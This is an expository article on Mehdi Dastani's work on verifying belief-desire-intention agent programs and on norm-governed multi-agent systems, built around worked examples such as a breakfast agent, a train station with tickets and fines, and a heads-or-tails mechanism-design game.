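# Mehdi Dastani on verifying agent programs and norm-governed multi-agent systems

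## Dastani's aim, and how agent programs and norms work

Mehdi Dastani is a professor of artificial intelligence at Utrecht University in the Netherlands, where he chairs the Intelligent Systems group. He designs programming languages for autonomous agents, which are programs that choose their own actions to pursue goals, and logics for proving what those programs will do. He also works on systems in which many agents act under norms, which are obligations and prohibitions that the system enforces by blocking or penalizing violations. Both lines of work bear on how much anyone can guarantee in advance about agents that decide for themselves.

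Dastani left Iran as a high-school student during the war with Iraq and came to the Netherlands in 1985. He studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Amsterdam and received his doctorate there in 1998, according to Utrecht University's biography of him. He came to logic partly because he had tried neural networks too early. In Utrecht University's *We were seen as programmers rather than proper researchers*, he recalls finding them unworkable in the early 1990s, with "a few dozen neurons at best" and almost no data. In 2001 he joined the Utrecht group of John-Jules Meyer, who approached AI through logic. Dastani says they hoped a programmer would only have to state a system's knowledge and goals, and the system would work out how to achieve them. He became professor in 2018 and succeeded Meyer as chair in 2022.

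Dastani now describes his aim as control. He called his inaugural lecture "Controllable Artificial Intelligence: A Human-centered Approach", and at the IntelliSys conference in 2023 he spoke on "Mastering Controllable AI: Ensuring Safe Autonomy". Class Central's catalogue entry for that talk, *Mastering Controllable AI*, describes norm-based mechanisms that monitor autonomous systems and intervene in their behaviour. The research summary on his Utrecht University page proposes monitors that check whether an AI system keeps to laws, protocols or ethical constraints, written so that the people concerned can understand them, change them and find out which ones the system is breaking.

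Dastani also does not think logic alone is enough. Rules have exceptions, and the exceptions need rules of their own, which is one reason the Utrecht group also experimented with systems that learn from experience. In ict-research.nl's *Integrated learning and reasoning in intelligent systems* (2024), Dastani describes his current goal as a general framework that combines machine learning with deliberate reasoning, and asks how one can influence agents "through interventions in their social settings". His technical work concerns how to keep AI under control. On the political and legal question of who should do so, the headline of NPO Radio 1's *Hoogleraar kunstmatige intelligentie Mehdi Dastani* (2026), from a broadcast on 12 November, quotes him as holding companies responsible.

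### An agent at home in the rain

Most of the programs Dastani studies follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. *BDI Logics* (2015), a handbook chapter, traces the model to the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of practical reasoning, in which intentions are desires the agent has committed itself to. In a BDI program, a belief is an entry in a list of facts, a goal is an entry in a list of situations to bring about, and an intention is a plan the program has adopted but not yet finished.

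Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, use a very small program of this kind as their running example. They wrote it in SimpleAPL, a language they cut down from a larger one to keep the exposition simple. The agent starts with two beliefs, that it is at home and that it is raining. It has two goals, to have had breakfast and to be at work, and it need not achieve them at the same moment. Four actions are open to it:

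| Action | The agent must believe | Change to its beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| `eat_breakfast` | home | adds breakfast |
| `walk_work` | home | adds work, removes home |
| `take_umbrella` | home | adds umbrella |
| `take_sunglasses` | home | adds sunglasses |

Two planning rules connect goals to actions. The first, r1, gets the agent to work:

`work <- home | if raining then take_umbrella else take_sunglasses; walk_work`

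The goal stands to the left of the arrow. Between the arrow and the bar comes the belief that makes the plan a sensible one, and after the bar comes the plan itself, so this agent picks up an umbrella or sunglasses and then walks. The second rule, r2, has a plan with a single step:

`breakfast <- home | eat_breakfast`

Anything missing from the belief list counts as false, which logicians call the closed-world assumption. The agent has no separate entry for "it is not raining", so it takes the sunglasses whenever "raining" is absent.

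To say exactly what the program does, Alechina and colleagues give it an operational semantics, a set of rules that defines every execution step the program can take. At any moment the agent is in a configuration $\langle \sigma, \gamma, \Pi \rangle$, where $\sigma$ is its set of beliefs, $\gamma$ its goals and $\Pi$ the plans it has under way. At the start $\Pi$ is empty. Rule r2 can apply at once, because breakfast is among the goals, home is among the beliefs and no plan from r2 is already running. Applying it puts `eat_breakfast` into $\Pi$. The next step could then be this one:

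$$\langle \{\text{home}, \text{raining}\}, \{\text{breakfast}, \text{work}\}, \{r_2 : \text{eat\_breakfast}\} \rangle \longrightarrow \langle \{\text{home}, \text{raining}, \text{breakfast}\}, \{\text{work}\}, \emptyset \rangle$$

The agent has gained a belief, dropped the goal that this belief satisfies, and finished the plan. The general rule behind the step covers every action $\alpha$ that stands at the head of a plan, with $\pi$ for whatever remains of the plan afterwards:

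$$\frac{r_i : \alpha;\pi \in \Pi \qquad \sigma \models_{\text{cwa}} \text{prec}_j(\alpha) \qquad T_j(\alpha, \sigma) = \sigma'}{\langle \sigma, \gamma, \Pi \rangle \longrightarrow \langle \sigma', \gamma', (\Pi \setminus \{r_i : \alpha;\pi\}) \cup \{r_i : \pi\} \rangle}$$

The conditions above the line are that the plan is under way, that the beliefs satisfy one of the action's preconditions, and that $\sigma'$ is the belief set after the update $T_j$. The step that these conditions permit is below the line. The new goal set $\gamma'$ is the old one without the goals the agent now believes it has achieved.

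Another rule applies when an action fails. If no precondition of the next action holds, the agent deletes the whole plan but keeps its beliefs and goals. Suppose the agent has adopted both plans and walks to work before eating. It no longer believes it is at home, so `eat_breakfast` cannot run and the agent deletes the breakfast plan. The goal of breakfast remains permanently, because no action leads back home. Whether this happens depends on the deliberation strategy, which is the order in which the interpreter adopts plans and executes their steps.

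Alechina and colleagues assume that the agent's beliefs about its surroundings are always correct and that its actions always succeed. This simplification matters for everything that follows, though they point out that one can relax it by adding the state of the environment to the model. Without that addition, proving that the agent will believe it is at work also proves that it will be at work, but only because the model assumes its beliefs are correct.

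### Why one can prove things about it

The rules fix every possible step, so they turn the program into a graph in which each node is a configuration and each arrow is a step. If the interpreter may mix the two plans in any order, the breakfast program's graph has exactly fifteen reachable configurations, counting the first. In twelve of them the agent is at home, with the work plan at any of four stages (not adopted, adopted, umbrella chosen, umbrella in hand) and breakfast at any of three (no plan, plan adopted, eaten). In the other three the agent is at work and has eaten breakfast, still has the breakfast plan pending, or has neither eaten nor kept a plan to eat. Execution can stop in only two of the fifteen, one where the agent has achieved both goals and one where it has missed breakfast.

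A model checker takes a graph like this and a formula, such as "every execution ends with both goals achieved", and tests algorithmically whether the formula holds. Here it does not hold, and the model checker could output the execution that violates it.

Theorem proving starts from axioms instead. Applied to this program, one axiom means that if the agent believes it is at home and its breakfast plan has not failed, it can eat, and after eating it believes it has had breakfast, with its other beliefs unchanged. Other axioms describe the tests in plans, the adoption of rules and the deliberation strategy. The prover tries to derive the desired statement from these axioms. Alechina and colleagues showed that the axioms are sound, so any statement derived from them is true in every model that satisfies them. They also showed that the axioms are complete, so every statement true in all those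 models has a derivation.

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues chose axioms partly for convenience. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, they explain that theorem provers were readily available for propositional dynamic logic (PDL), the logic of program executions on which they built theirs, but they knew of no model-checking framework for it. That reason would no longer hold if such a framework became available. The 2010 paper gives a more lasting reason. A developer who wants to know how the same agent behaves under another deliberation strategy can keep the translation of the program and replace only the axioms for the strategy. Dastani has also used model checking for systems with norms. In *On the Semantics*, Astefanoaei, Dastani and colleagues used the model checker that comes with the programming system Maude to test whether particular systems enforce their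 norms.

### A ticket, a gate and a fine

All of this concerns a single agent whose code can be inspected, but many systems can't be inspected this way. The 2008 paper *Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, uses a simulated train station as an everyday example. The norm is that passengers ought to buy a ticket before they go onto the platform or board a train.

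The station can put up gates that open only for ticket holders. This is regimentation, which enforces a norm by making its violation impossible. Or it can leave the platform open and charge ten euros to anyone who stands there without a ticket. The fine is a sanction, a change that the system imposes after a violation, and it presupposes a monitor, the component that observes what passengers do and decides whether they have broken the norm. (In the authors' language, "counts-as" rules make that decision by classifying certain facts as violations.)

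Gates are the safer choice for some norms, but checking every passenger creates queues. Dastani and colleagues object more generally that regimentation drastically reduces the agents' autonomy. A locked gate would stop a passenger from running onto the platform after a lost child, whereas with sanctions she could go through and pay the fine later. Sanctions depend on observation, however, because the station can only fine violations it detects.

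The two mechanisms also support different guarantees. If the gate works, one can prove that nobody without a ticket reaches the platform. For the fine, one can prove from the station's program alone only that a violation leads to the fine. Whether passengers then buy tickets depends on whether they know about the fine and how much ten euros matters to them. In *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre give a name to the problem of getting agents to follow the norms a designer has laid down. They analyse it with game theory, which requires the agents' preferences to be stated explicitly.

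Whoever writes an agent can build the control into it. For example, the owner of a commuting agent could add a ticket purchase to its travel plan and prove, with the methods above, that the agent never boards without a ticket. A station operator cannot do this for other people's agents, so Dastani and colleagues assume that the agents' internal workings may be unknown, and they do not require that agents can reason about norms. Instead, the station's program registers an agent's action, works out its effect, checks for violations and applies any sanction.

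It must still be able to see every action, and the program itself must determine what each action does to the shared environment. The second condition holds automatically in a simulation, where a passenger stays outside if the program blocks the action "enter". It can fail in a real station, where people jump over gates.

Dastani works on both kinds of control. His Utrecht University profile describes models of agents that decide by reasoning about norms, responsibility and emotions, and the later language N-2APL lets programmers write such norm-aware agents. His university page also lists a project on control through the environment, which treats highways as organisations that monitor vehicles, redirect traffic, change the speed limit and penalise violations.

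Recent work on AI agents draws the same distinctions. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) treats the choice between regimentation and enforcement as a decision about a system's architecture. It contrasts building codes, which inspectors can check once against a design before construction, with agents that make decisions every day and so need continuous checks on their behaviour. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing language-model agents that can report one another. A reported agent may be removed, after which it earns nothing more. The monitor and the sanction are easy to recognise here, but judging what counts as a violation is harder, because the norms include such things as not posting toxic content. The paper assumes an oracle that can tell. In the train station example, by contrast, a violation can be determined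 from two listed facts, that the passenger is on the platform and that the passenger has no ticket.

### 3APL, 2APL and 2OPL

Koen Hindriks, Meyer and others introduced 3APL, a language for agents with beliefs, goals and plans, in the late 1990s, before Dastani arrived in Utrecht. Dastani then developed 2APL as its more practical successor, and a later project extended 2APL with modules. Dastani and Meyer worked with Natasha Alechina and Brian Logan, who were then both at Nottingham, on *A Logic of Agent Programs* (2007), which presented SimpleAPL as a fragment of 3APL, together with a first logic for it. 3APL and 2APL are both richer than SimpleAPL, with first-order formulas in place of bare facts and more kinds of action and rule. With the logician Wojciech Jamroga, Dastani moved from single programs to groups of agents. In *Reasoning about Strategic Properties*, they study whether some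 of the agents in a system can bring about a given state of their environment, or keep the system out of a bad one.

The norm language was developed in parallel. When Dastani, Davide Grossi, Meyer and Nick Tinnemeier wrote the train-station paper in 2008, one existing platform for electronic institutions allowed no violations, and another allowed them but had no built-in response. Their language was meant to fill that gap. Dastani, Tinnemeier and Meyer (2009) continued the work in a handbook chapter, *A Programming Language for Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, and in 2010 Tinnemeier defended a doctoral thesis at Utrecht on an organisation-oriented programming language. This line of work is known as 2OPL. A programmer uses 2APL to write an agent and 2OPL to write the organisation around it. The agents in that organisation may come from other programmers and be written in another language.

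## Proving what agent programs will do

A proof about the breakfast agent has to cover its deliberation strategy as well as its program. In 2007, Alechina and colleagues wrote the strategy into the translation of the program, so each new strategy needed a new translation. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2008), in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies*, moved the strategy into the axioms. That version covered two strategies, but the theorem linking the logic to the program covered only runs that ended with no plans left. A plan whose next action could not run stayed on the agent's list, so the theorem did not apply if the agent adopted the breakfast plan, walked to work and then could not eat. The 2010 paper adds a way to record failure and two more strategies.

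### Statements about executions

PDL has two operators for a program $\rho$. The formula $\langle\rho\rangle\varphi$ means that some execution of $\rho$ ends in a state where $\varphi$ holds, and $[\rho]\varphi$ means that every execution does. Programs can be built from smaller ones: $\rho_1;\rho_2$ runs $\rho_1$ and then $\rho_2$, $\rho_1\cup\rho_2$ runs one or the other, $\rho^*$ repeats $\rho$ any finite number of times, and $\rho_1\parallel\rho_2$ interleaves the steps of both.

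With the second operator, $[\rho]\varphi$ is true for any $\varphi$ if $\rho$ cannot run at all. A guarantee that the agent will achieve $\varphi$ must therefore include the claim that some execution of $\rho$ exists, and Alechina and colleagues write $\langle[\rho]\rangle\varphi$ for the two claims together. Both operators concern only finite executions, so an execution that loops forever cannot make $[\rho]\varphi$ false.

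They add a belief operator and a goal operator to this. $Bp$ is true when $p$ is on the agent's list of beliefs, and $Gp$ when it is on the list of goals. A SimpleAPL agent only looks up its beliefs in a list, whereas many logics of belief assume that an agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs. In *Using Theorem Proving to Verify Properties of Agent Programs*, Alechina and colleagues insist that the logic should describe what the program actually computes. The axiom $Bp \to \neg Gp$ keeps the two lists from overlapping.

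The strategy enters through flags, which are extra true-or-false entries in each state. Every plan $i$ has three: $start_i$ when the agent has adopted the plan, $step_i$ when the plan has just had its turn, and $fail_i$ when its next action could not run. Under the most permissive strategy, this axiom governs the adoption of a plan:

$$\neg start_i \land G\kappa_i \land B\beta_i \land \varphi \;\to\; \langle[\delta_{r_i}]\rangle(start_i \land \varphi)$$

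Here $\delta_{r_i}$ is the act of applying rule $r_i$, $\kappa_i$ is the rule's goal and $\beta_i$ is its belief condition. The formula $\varphi$ stands for anything that does not mention $start_i$, and it appears on both sides to show that nothing else changes. Replacing $\neg start_i$ with $\bigwedge_j \neg start_j$, which means that no plan is under way, gives a different strategy in which the agent must finish one plan before it adopts another. A companion axiom rules out adoption in all other cases and changes in the same way. The other axioms can stay as they are.

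### Four ways to run the breakfast program

The table lists the four strategies, with one possible run under each on a rainy morning. Rule r1 is for getting to work, r2 is for breakfast, and "rain?" is the test in the work plan.

| Strategy | What the interpreter repeats | A possible run | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully interleaved | Adopt a plan, or execute one step of any current plan | r1, rain?, `take_umbrella`, `walk_work` | No breakfast |
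| Non-interleaved | Adopt one plan and execute it to the end | r1, rain?, `take_umbrella`, `walk_work` | No breakfast |
| Alternating, single-action | Adopt a plan if possible, then execute one step of one plan | r1, rain?, r2, `take_umbrella`, `walk_work`, `eat_breakfast` fails | No breakfast |
| Alternating, multi-action | Adopt a plan if possible, then execute one step of every plan | r1, rain?, r2, `take_umbrella`, `eat_breakfast`, `walk_work` | Both goals |

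Under all four strategies, some execution achieves both goals. For example, a non-interleaved agent that picks r2 first eats and then goes to work. But the alternating multi-action strategy is the only one under which every completed execution achieves both.

The proof depends on what the agent can't do. Suppose it has adopted r1 and checked for rain. The flag $step_1$ is now true and r2 is still applicable, and from the axioms for this strategy one can derive

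$$[\texttt{take\_umbrella}]\bot$$

where $\bot$ is a contradiction. A contradiction can hold after every execution of an action only if the action has no executions, so the agent cannot pick up the umbrella yet. It has to adopt the breakfast plan first. In the next round each plan takes one step, the umbrella in one and breakfast in the other, and the agent walks to work in the round after that. If it adopts r2 at the start instead, it eats immediately.

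Writing $\xi$ for the translated program and *init* for "all flags are false", Alechina and colleagues state the result as

$$\textit{init} \land B\,\text{home} \land B\,\text{raining} \land G\,\text{breakfast} \land G\,\text{work} \;\to\; \langle[\xi]\rangle(B\,\text{breakfast} \land B\,\text{work})$$

This is slightly too strong if taken literally, because the expression $\xi$ also describes a run that stops after breakfast, when the agent hasn't yet adopted the plan for work and isn't at work. The guarantee holds for runs that continue until the agent has nothing left to do.

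It is also more fragile than it looks, because the program doesn't require breakfast to come before work. The agent gets breakfast because the plan for getting to work happens to be three steps long. If the plan consists of walking alone, without the umbrella or sunglasses, the agent can adopt r1 and leave in the first round. If the agent takes the umbrella without checking the weather, walking and eating fall in the same round, and either may come first. A programmer who cares about breakfast would do better to make it a condition of r1, by replacing `home` in the rule with `home and breakfast`. All four strategies then lead to both goals.

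### What the proof secures, and what it costs

Soundness and completeness connect the axioms to a class of mathematical models that don't exactly match the program. In the models, an action such as walking is available in any state, but the program can walk only when walking is the next step of a plan it has adopted. When a plan fails, the operational semantics deletes it at once, while in the models its remaining steps still occur but have no effect.

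Alechina and colleagues prove a correspondence theorem for each strategy: the program can get from its initial configuration to a configuration $c$ if and only if the model contains a path, of the form $\xi$ describes, from the matching initial state to a state that matches $c$. Because of this theorem, a derivation in the logic establishes a fact about the program's runs. The theorem concerns the program as the operational semantics defines it, so a bug in the interpreter could still make the agent behave differently from what was proved.

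Like the semantics, the theorems assume that beliefs are correct and actions succeed, and they apply only to finite programs without variables. Full 3APL has variables, but its domains are finite, so one can replace a rule about any room with a separate copy for each room, although this makes the program longer.

The translation $\xi$ grows only in proportion to the program, but the axioms must state what each action leaves unchanged, and their number can grow exponentially. Deciding whether they imply a given property can then take time doubly exponential in their total length, which makes the whole procedure triple exponential in the size of the program. For a sense of scale, $2^{2^{2^n}}$ is 65,536 for $n=2$ and has 78 digits for $n=3$.

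That bound is for the worst case, and small programs can be easy. In the theorem-proving chapter, Alechina and colleagues consider a vacuum cleaner with two rooms to clean and a battery that lasts for one. They prove that after three plans (clean, recharge, clean) it has always finished both rooms. The theorem prover MSPASS confirmed that it can finish in three plans, a check they call "virtually instantaneous". But they had written the input by hand. Generating it automatically in the simplest way would take 64 versions of one axiom for each action, because the agent has 16 possible sets of beliefs and four possible sets of goals. They acknowledge that this more or less reduces theorem proving to model checking, since the axioms list the transitions one at a time.

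Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose this method. Alechina (2012), in *Reasoning about Plan Revision in Agent Programs*, a talk on joint work with Dastani, Logan and Meyer, describes theorem proving as the more complex of the two problems but easier to use with infinite domains. The talk also extends the logic to agents that repair their plans. If moving right fails, for instance, the vacuum cleaner can switch to a slower, more reliable way of moving. The logic needs a new operator to express that an agent has a particular plan, because which repair applies depends on what remains of the old plan.

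### Two agents and a scheduler

In Dastani and Jamroga's 2010 work, several BDI programs run concurrently in a shared environment. The agents' steps are interleaved, and their beliefs may now be false. For example, an agent may still believe that a block is free after another agent has put something on it.

The two of them use ATL, whose basic formula $\langle\langle A\rangle\rangle F\varphi$ means that the agents in group $A$ have a strategy that eventually makes $\varphi$ true, whatever everyone else does. With $G$ in place of $F$, the strategy keeps $\varphi$ true forever. (This $G$ does not stand for goals.) Each agent's choices may depend only on its own state. If its beliefs, goals and plans are the same in two situations, it has to make the same choice in both, even if the tower is standing in one and has fallen in the other.

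Their example is a blocks world, a toy setting in which agents stack blocks. Neither agent can build the tower alone, so $\langle\langle 1\rangle\rangle F\,\text{tower}$ and $\langle\langle 2\rangle\rangle F\,\text{tower}$ are both false. This would be the case if, for example, each agent could move only some of the blocks the tower needs. Together they can build it, so $\langle\langle 1,2\rangle\rangle F\,\text{tower}$ should be true.

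The claim is false as it stands. A scheduler that belongs to neither agent decides whose turn it is, and ATL requires a strategy that works against everything outside the group. That includes a scheduler that gives agent 1 every turn, so that agent 2's part of the work never gets done. Almost any guarantee that agents will bring something about fails for the same reason. Guarantees that they will prevent something hold somewhat more often, because an agent that never gets a turn can't cause it, although the group may have needed that agent to stop another one.

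The remedy is a fairness condition. If $act_i$ means that agent $i$ has just taken a step, one can write

$$\langle\langle 1,2\rangle\rangle\big((GF\,act_1 \land GF\,act_2) \to F\,\text{tower}\big)$$

where $GF$ means "again and again, forever". The formula requires the tower only on schedules that never stop giving both agents turns, and on those schedules the two agents can build it. Fairness sets no limit on the waiting in between, so this is no promise that the tower will be ready by any particular time. It is also an assumption about the platform that runs the agents, and somebody has to check that the real scheduler satisfies it.

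Formulas that combine temporal operators in this way belong to ATL\*, a richer logic that is harder to check. In *Reasoning about Strategies under Partial Observability and Fairness Constraints*, Busard and Pecheur (2013) put the fairness conditions in the model rather than in the formulas, which can then stay within ATL. They cite Dastani and Jamroga's programs as an application.

### How large a system one can check

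For agents that see only part of the situation and choose by their present state, *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023) gives the complexity of checking a formula as $\Delta_2^P$-complete for ATL and PSPACE-complete for ATL\*. The first class means polynomial time with an oracle for NP problems, and the second means polynomial memory. If the agents may also use everything they have observed in the past, the problem becomes undecidable, which is a good reason to base strategies on the present state alone.

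Those figures are relative to the size of the model, and the model can be exponentially larger than the program. Each additional fact that an agent may or may not believe can double the agent's number of states, and each additional agent multiplies the total. The breakfast program has fifteen configurations, so ten copies running side by side without affecting one another would have $15^{10}$, or about 577 billion. Unfolding a program into a model and checking an ATL\* formula can therefore take memory exponential in the length of the program.

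Most of those 577 billion states differ only in which agent is further ahead. If two steps do not affect each other, their order makes no difference, and a checker can often keep one order and discard the rest, a technique called partial-order reduction. *STV+Reductions* (2023) presents a tool that does this automatically for strategic properties. Its examples include a controller for trains at a gate and two simple voting systems. Partial-order reduction helps when the interleaving of agents' steps makes the model large, but it does much less for a single agent with many possible beliefs.

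*Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents* (2020) points out that the usual semantics for systems of asynchronous agents ignored executions that end and gave unnatural results for strategies that run into a deadlock. Ending is normal for agent programs. The breakfast agent, for example, stops as soon as it has nothing left to do. The paper proposes a modified semantics and proves that the reduction still works under it.

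Even so, in the experiments that *Multi-Valued Verification* reviews, verification was "feasible only for very small models". The paper's own approach merges many states into one, which reduces the computation needed for checking, but the result for some formulas may then be neither true nor false.

### Checking the code that runs

For a single agent, model checking has come closer to everyday use. Alechina and colleagues list several approaches that existed by 2010. Dastani and others had used Maude, which is based on rewriting rules, to encode programs written in a language similar to SimpleAPL, along with their execution strategies. Rafael Bordini and colleagues translated programs in Jason, another BDI language, either into the input language of the model checker Spin or into Java, which Java PathFinder can check. A developer needs no axioms to use any of these tools. Alechina objected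 in 2012 that such tools scaled badly, had trouble with an unlimited range of inputs, and treated beliefs and goals as ordinary data, without using the logical connections between them.

Agent Java PathFinder, a later tool built for BDI languages, removes one source of error by exhaustively checking the same code that the agent will later run. For that reason, *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for agents written in GWENDOLEN. The check takes place before the agent runs, so it does not slow the agent down. The paper's example property is that the agent will eventually believe it has reached its goal location. The check covers only the agent's decisions, so a robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy this property in the wrong place.

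Systems of many agents are still hard to verify. *Can Proof Assistants Verify Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025) describes model checking them as potentially as intractable as testing them thoroughly, because the possibilities multiply. It turns instead to proof assistants, programs in which a person develops a proof and the computer checks each step. In *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025), other researchers put ATL to a different use, producing an agent's plans.

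Agents built on large language models (LLMs) raise a more basic problem, because nobody can write down rules for every step such a model will take. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one way around this. The verifier treats the language model as an oracle with unpredictable answers and checks the workflow around it. A state records the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls, and a policy might forbid any state in which personal data is exposed. One system, AgentProof, compiles such policies into small automata and checks them against the workflow graph. If the check covers every answer the model could give, and the graph contains everything the agent can do, the result holds however badly the model behaves. Probabilistic model checking can estimate how likely an unsafe state is, but somebody has to supply the probabilities.

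Getting a complete graph is the difficult part. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, observe that the "program" of such an agent is scattered across prompts, tools, memories, workflows and records of past runs. They want agents to have enough structure that developers can specify their behaviour, check it before deployment and monitor it afterwards. The breakfast agent's program, about a dozen lines long, had that structure from the start.

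## Programming norms into the environment and checking their effect

A 2OPL program for a car park lists the facts that hold at the start, the effects of each action, and two kinds of rule that together express norms. Bulling and Dastani (2011), in *Verifying Normative Behaviour via Normative Mechanism Design*, give a parking norm as an example:

`{carParked, not pay} => {violPark}`

`{violPark} => {fine50}`

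The first line is a counts-as rule, which classifies parking a car without paying as a parking violation. The second is a sanction rule, which imposes a 50-euro fine for the violation. The language uses the philosopher John Searle's distinction between brute facts, such as where the car is, and institutional facts, such as violations, which exist only because a rule creates them. Counts-as rules derive institutional facts from brute facts, and sanction rules derive new brute facts, such as the fine, from institutional ones.

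### From parking to the fine

Suppose a driver parks without paying. The interpreter looks up the effect of parking and adds `carParked` to the facts. It then applies the counts-as rules until they produce nothing new, which yields `violPark`, and applies the sanction rules to the result, which yields `fine50`. The next action, by any agent, starts from a state that includes the fine. Regimentation uses the same cycle. If the rules would produce a reserved violation, written $\text{viol}_\bot$, the interpreter does not carry out the action.

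Small choices in this cycle affect how the norm applies to drivers. The interpreter recomputes violations after every action, but a fine stays among the facts once it is added. A driver who parks before paying at the ticket machine is no longer in violation after paying, but still has the fine. A driver who never pays gets the same single fine, because adding `fine50` to the facts again changes nothing.

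### Proving that the fine follows

The logic that Dastani and colleagues built for such programs in 2008 is a variant of PDL in which the rules become axioms. For the car park, these would be $\text{carParked} \land \neg\text{pay} \to \text{violPark}$ and $\text{violPark} \to \text{fine50}$. Another axiom gives the effect of parking and leaves all other facts unchanged. Together they yield

$$\neg\text{carParked} \land \neg\text{pay} \;\to\; [\text{park}](\text{violPark} \land \text{fine50})$$

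Once the car is parked, still nobody has paid, so the first rule produces the violation and the second produces the fine. The train station has a similar formula, and another for a passenger who buys a ticket first and is not fined. The station's program also makes it impossible to board without a ticket. Dastani and colleagues prove this as $[\text{enter};\text{embark}]\bot$, in the same way as they proved earlier that an agent could not yet pick up its umbrella. Boarding would put a passenger without a ticket on the train, which implies $\text{viol}_\bot$, and $\text{viol}_\bot$ implies a contradiction.

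One of their axioms needs repair, though. It makes an action possible whenever the action's precondition holds, and the precondition for boarding does not mention a ticket. The axioms therefore imply that boarding without a ticket is both possible and impossible. That makes the state before boarding contradictory and, by the same reasoning, the program's initial state as well. The axiom should make an exception for actions with a forbidden result. The proof about boarding is still valid because it does not use this axiom.

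Aştefănoaei, Dastani and colleagues (2009), in *On the Semantics and Verification of Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, applied model checking to a similar station. Their passenger has a plan to enter and board without buying a ticket. With the rule against boarding switched off, the model checker confirmed that the passenger would pay a fine, and it returned a run in which the passenger boards without a ticket. With the rule switched on, the interpreter blocked the passenger's next step, which was to board. Nobody boarded without a ticket, but the system stopped, which shows that a regimented norm can hold simply because an agent is stuck.

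They also found a gap in the cycle. Suppose a driver runs a red light and the system takes the fine from the driver's bank account, pushing the balance below the bank's limit. This is a second violation with its own fee, but the interpreter has already applied its counts-as rules for this step, so the second violation goes unpunished, at least until somebody acts again. Aştefănoaei and colleagues close the gap by applying both sets of rules in turn until nothing changes. This process may never end unless the rules meet certain restrictions.

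In another version, sanctions run separately from the agents' actions, as when someone processes a speed camera's pictures later. Then even "every violation leads to a fine" needs a fairness condition that a rule that remains applicable must eventually take effect. This condition is much like the one for the two agents building a tower.

### From the fine to the driver's choice

*Normative Programs and Normative Mechanism Design* (Bulling and Dastani, 2011) proposes using mechanism design to study whether the fine makes drivers pay. Mechanism design is the part of game theory that looks for rules under which self-interested participants produce a desired outcome.

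They model the environment as a concurrent game structure, in which all agents act at the same time. It has a set of agents, a set $Q$ of states with one initial state, a list of the joint actions possible in each state, and a function that gives the next state for each of these actions. A state is a set of facts, under the closed-world assumption. Each joint action has a precondition $P$ and an effect $E$, and is possible in state $q$ if $q$ satisfies $P$ and the resulting state $q \oplus E$ belongs to $Q$.

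A norm set $N$ consists of counts-as rules and sanction rules. Updating a structure $M$ with $N$ means applying to each state the sanctions that $N$ prescribes for it, then recomputing the possible joint actions from the same preconditions and effects. The result, here written $M^N$, is another concurrent game structure.

An agent's preferences are a ranked list of formulas with numbers attached:

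$$(\varphi_1, u_1), \ldots, (\varphi_{l-1}, u_{l-1}), (\top, 0)$$

The formulas belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), which uses the operators $F$ and $G$ from ATL to describe a single infinite path. The agent's payoff is the number attached to the first formula that is true of the path. Since $\top$ is true of every path, the agent always gets a payoff. A strategy picks an action for each state, regardless of what happened before, so one strategy per agent determines the whole path. If the strategies combine into an impossible joint action, every agent gets $-1$.

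A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no agent can raise its payoff by changing only its own strategy. The designer supplies a function $f$ that assigns a formula, the desired behaviour, to each preference profile $\gamma$ in a set $\textit{Prefs}$. A profile contains one preference list for each agent. The norm set $N$ then implements $f$ in Nash equilibrium if

$$\text{for all } \gamma \in \textit{Prefs} \text{ and all } s \in NE(M^N, \gamma): \quad \text{path}(s) \models f(\gamma)$$

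In words, whichever of the listed preferences the agents have, every equilibrium of the game with the norms produces the desired behaviour.

### Heads or tails

Bulling and Dastani illustrate the definitions with a game for two agents. Each agent shows heads or tails, and the environment records the result using the marks $m_1$ and $m_2$. Two heads leave no marks, two tails leave $m_1$, and a mixed result leaves both. The game then returns to the start.

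In the first preference profile, agent 1 gets 1 if both marks ever appear together, $F(m_1 \land m_2)$, and agent 2 gets 1 if $m_2$ ever appears, $F m_2$. Each gets 0 otherwise. The designer wants the two marks never to appear together, $G\neg(m_1 \land m_2)$. Under the norm set, a state with both marks counts as a violation $v$, and the sanction for $v$ removes $m_1$.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Marks without the norm | Payoffs without the norm | Payoffs with the norm |
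|---|---|---|---|
| heads, heads | none | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| heads, tails | $m_1, m_2$ | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| tails, heads | $m_1, m_2$ | 1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| tails, tails | $m_1$ | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without the norm, only a mixed result produces $m_2$, so a mixed result satisfies both agents. If both show the same side, either can gain by switching. The equilibria are therefore the two mixed results, and both violate the designer's formula.

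The norm changes the state $\{m_1, m_2\}$ into $\{m_2\}$, so no state with both marks exists any longer. But the effect of showing heads and tails is still to set both marks. By the definition above, this joint action is now impossible, which gives the payoffs of $-1$. An agent in a mixed combination can now gain by matching the other, and neither gains by switching if they already match, so the equilibria are two heads and two tails. Neither equilibrium produces both marks, so the norm set implements the desired behaviour.

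The norm looks like a sanction, but nobody in this game ever loses a mark. It works by regimentation, which makes the result much stronger than the definition requires. Payoffs on the lists are never negative, so matching beats $-1$ whatever the agents want, and this norm set would implement the same behaviour for any preferences. But it doesn't help the agents match, because they choose at the same moment with nothing to indicate whether to settle on heads or tails.

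### Drivers who don't mind the fine

The parking fine can become a barrier in the same way. After the update, the state with an unpaid car also contains `fine50`, but the effect of parking is only `carParked`, so a driver without a fine could no longer park without paying. To let drivers park without paying and be fined for it, the designer has to list a second version of parking whose effect includes the fine. If no state contains a fine before the update, a driver who hasn't paid can use only the first version before the update and only the second after it. Norms can thus create transitions as well as remove them, which Bulling and Dastani name as a main difference from earlier work. The 2OPL interpreter doesn't need a second version, because it adds the fine after computing the effect of the action.

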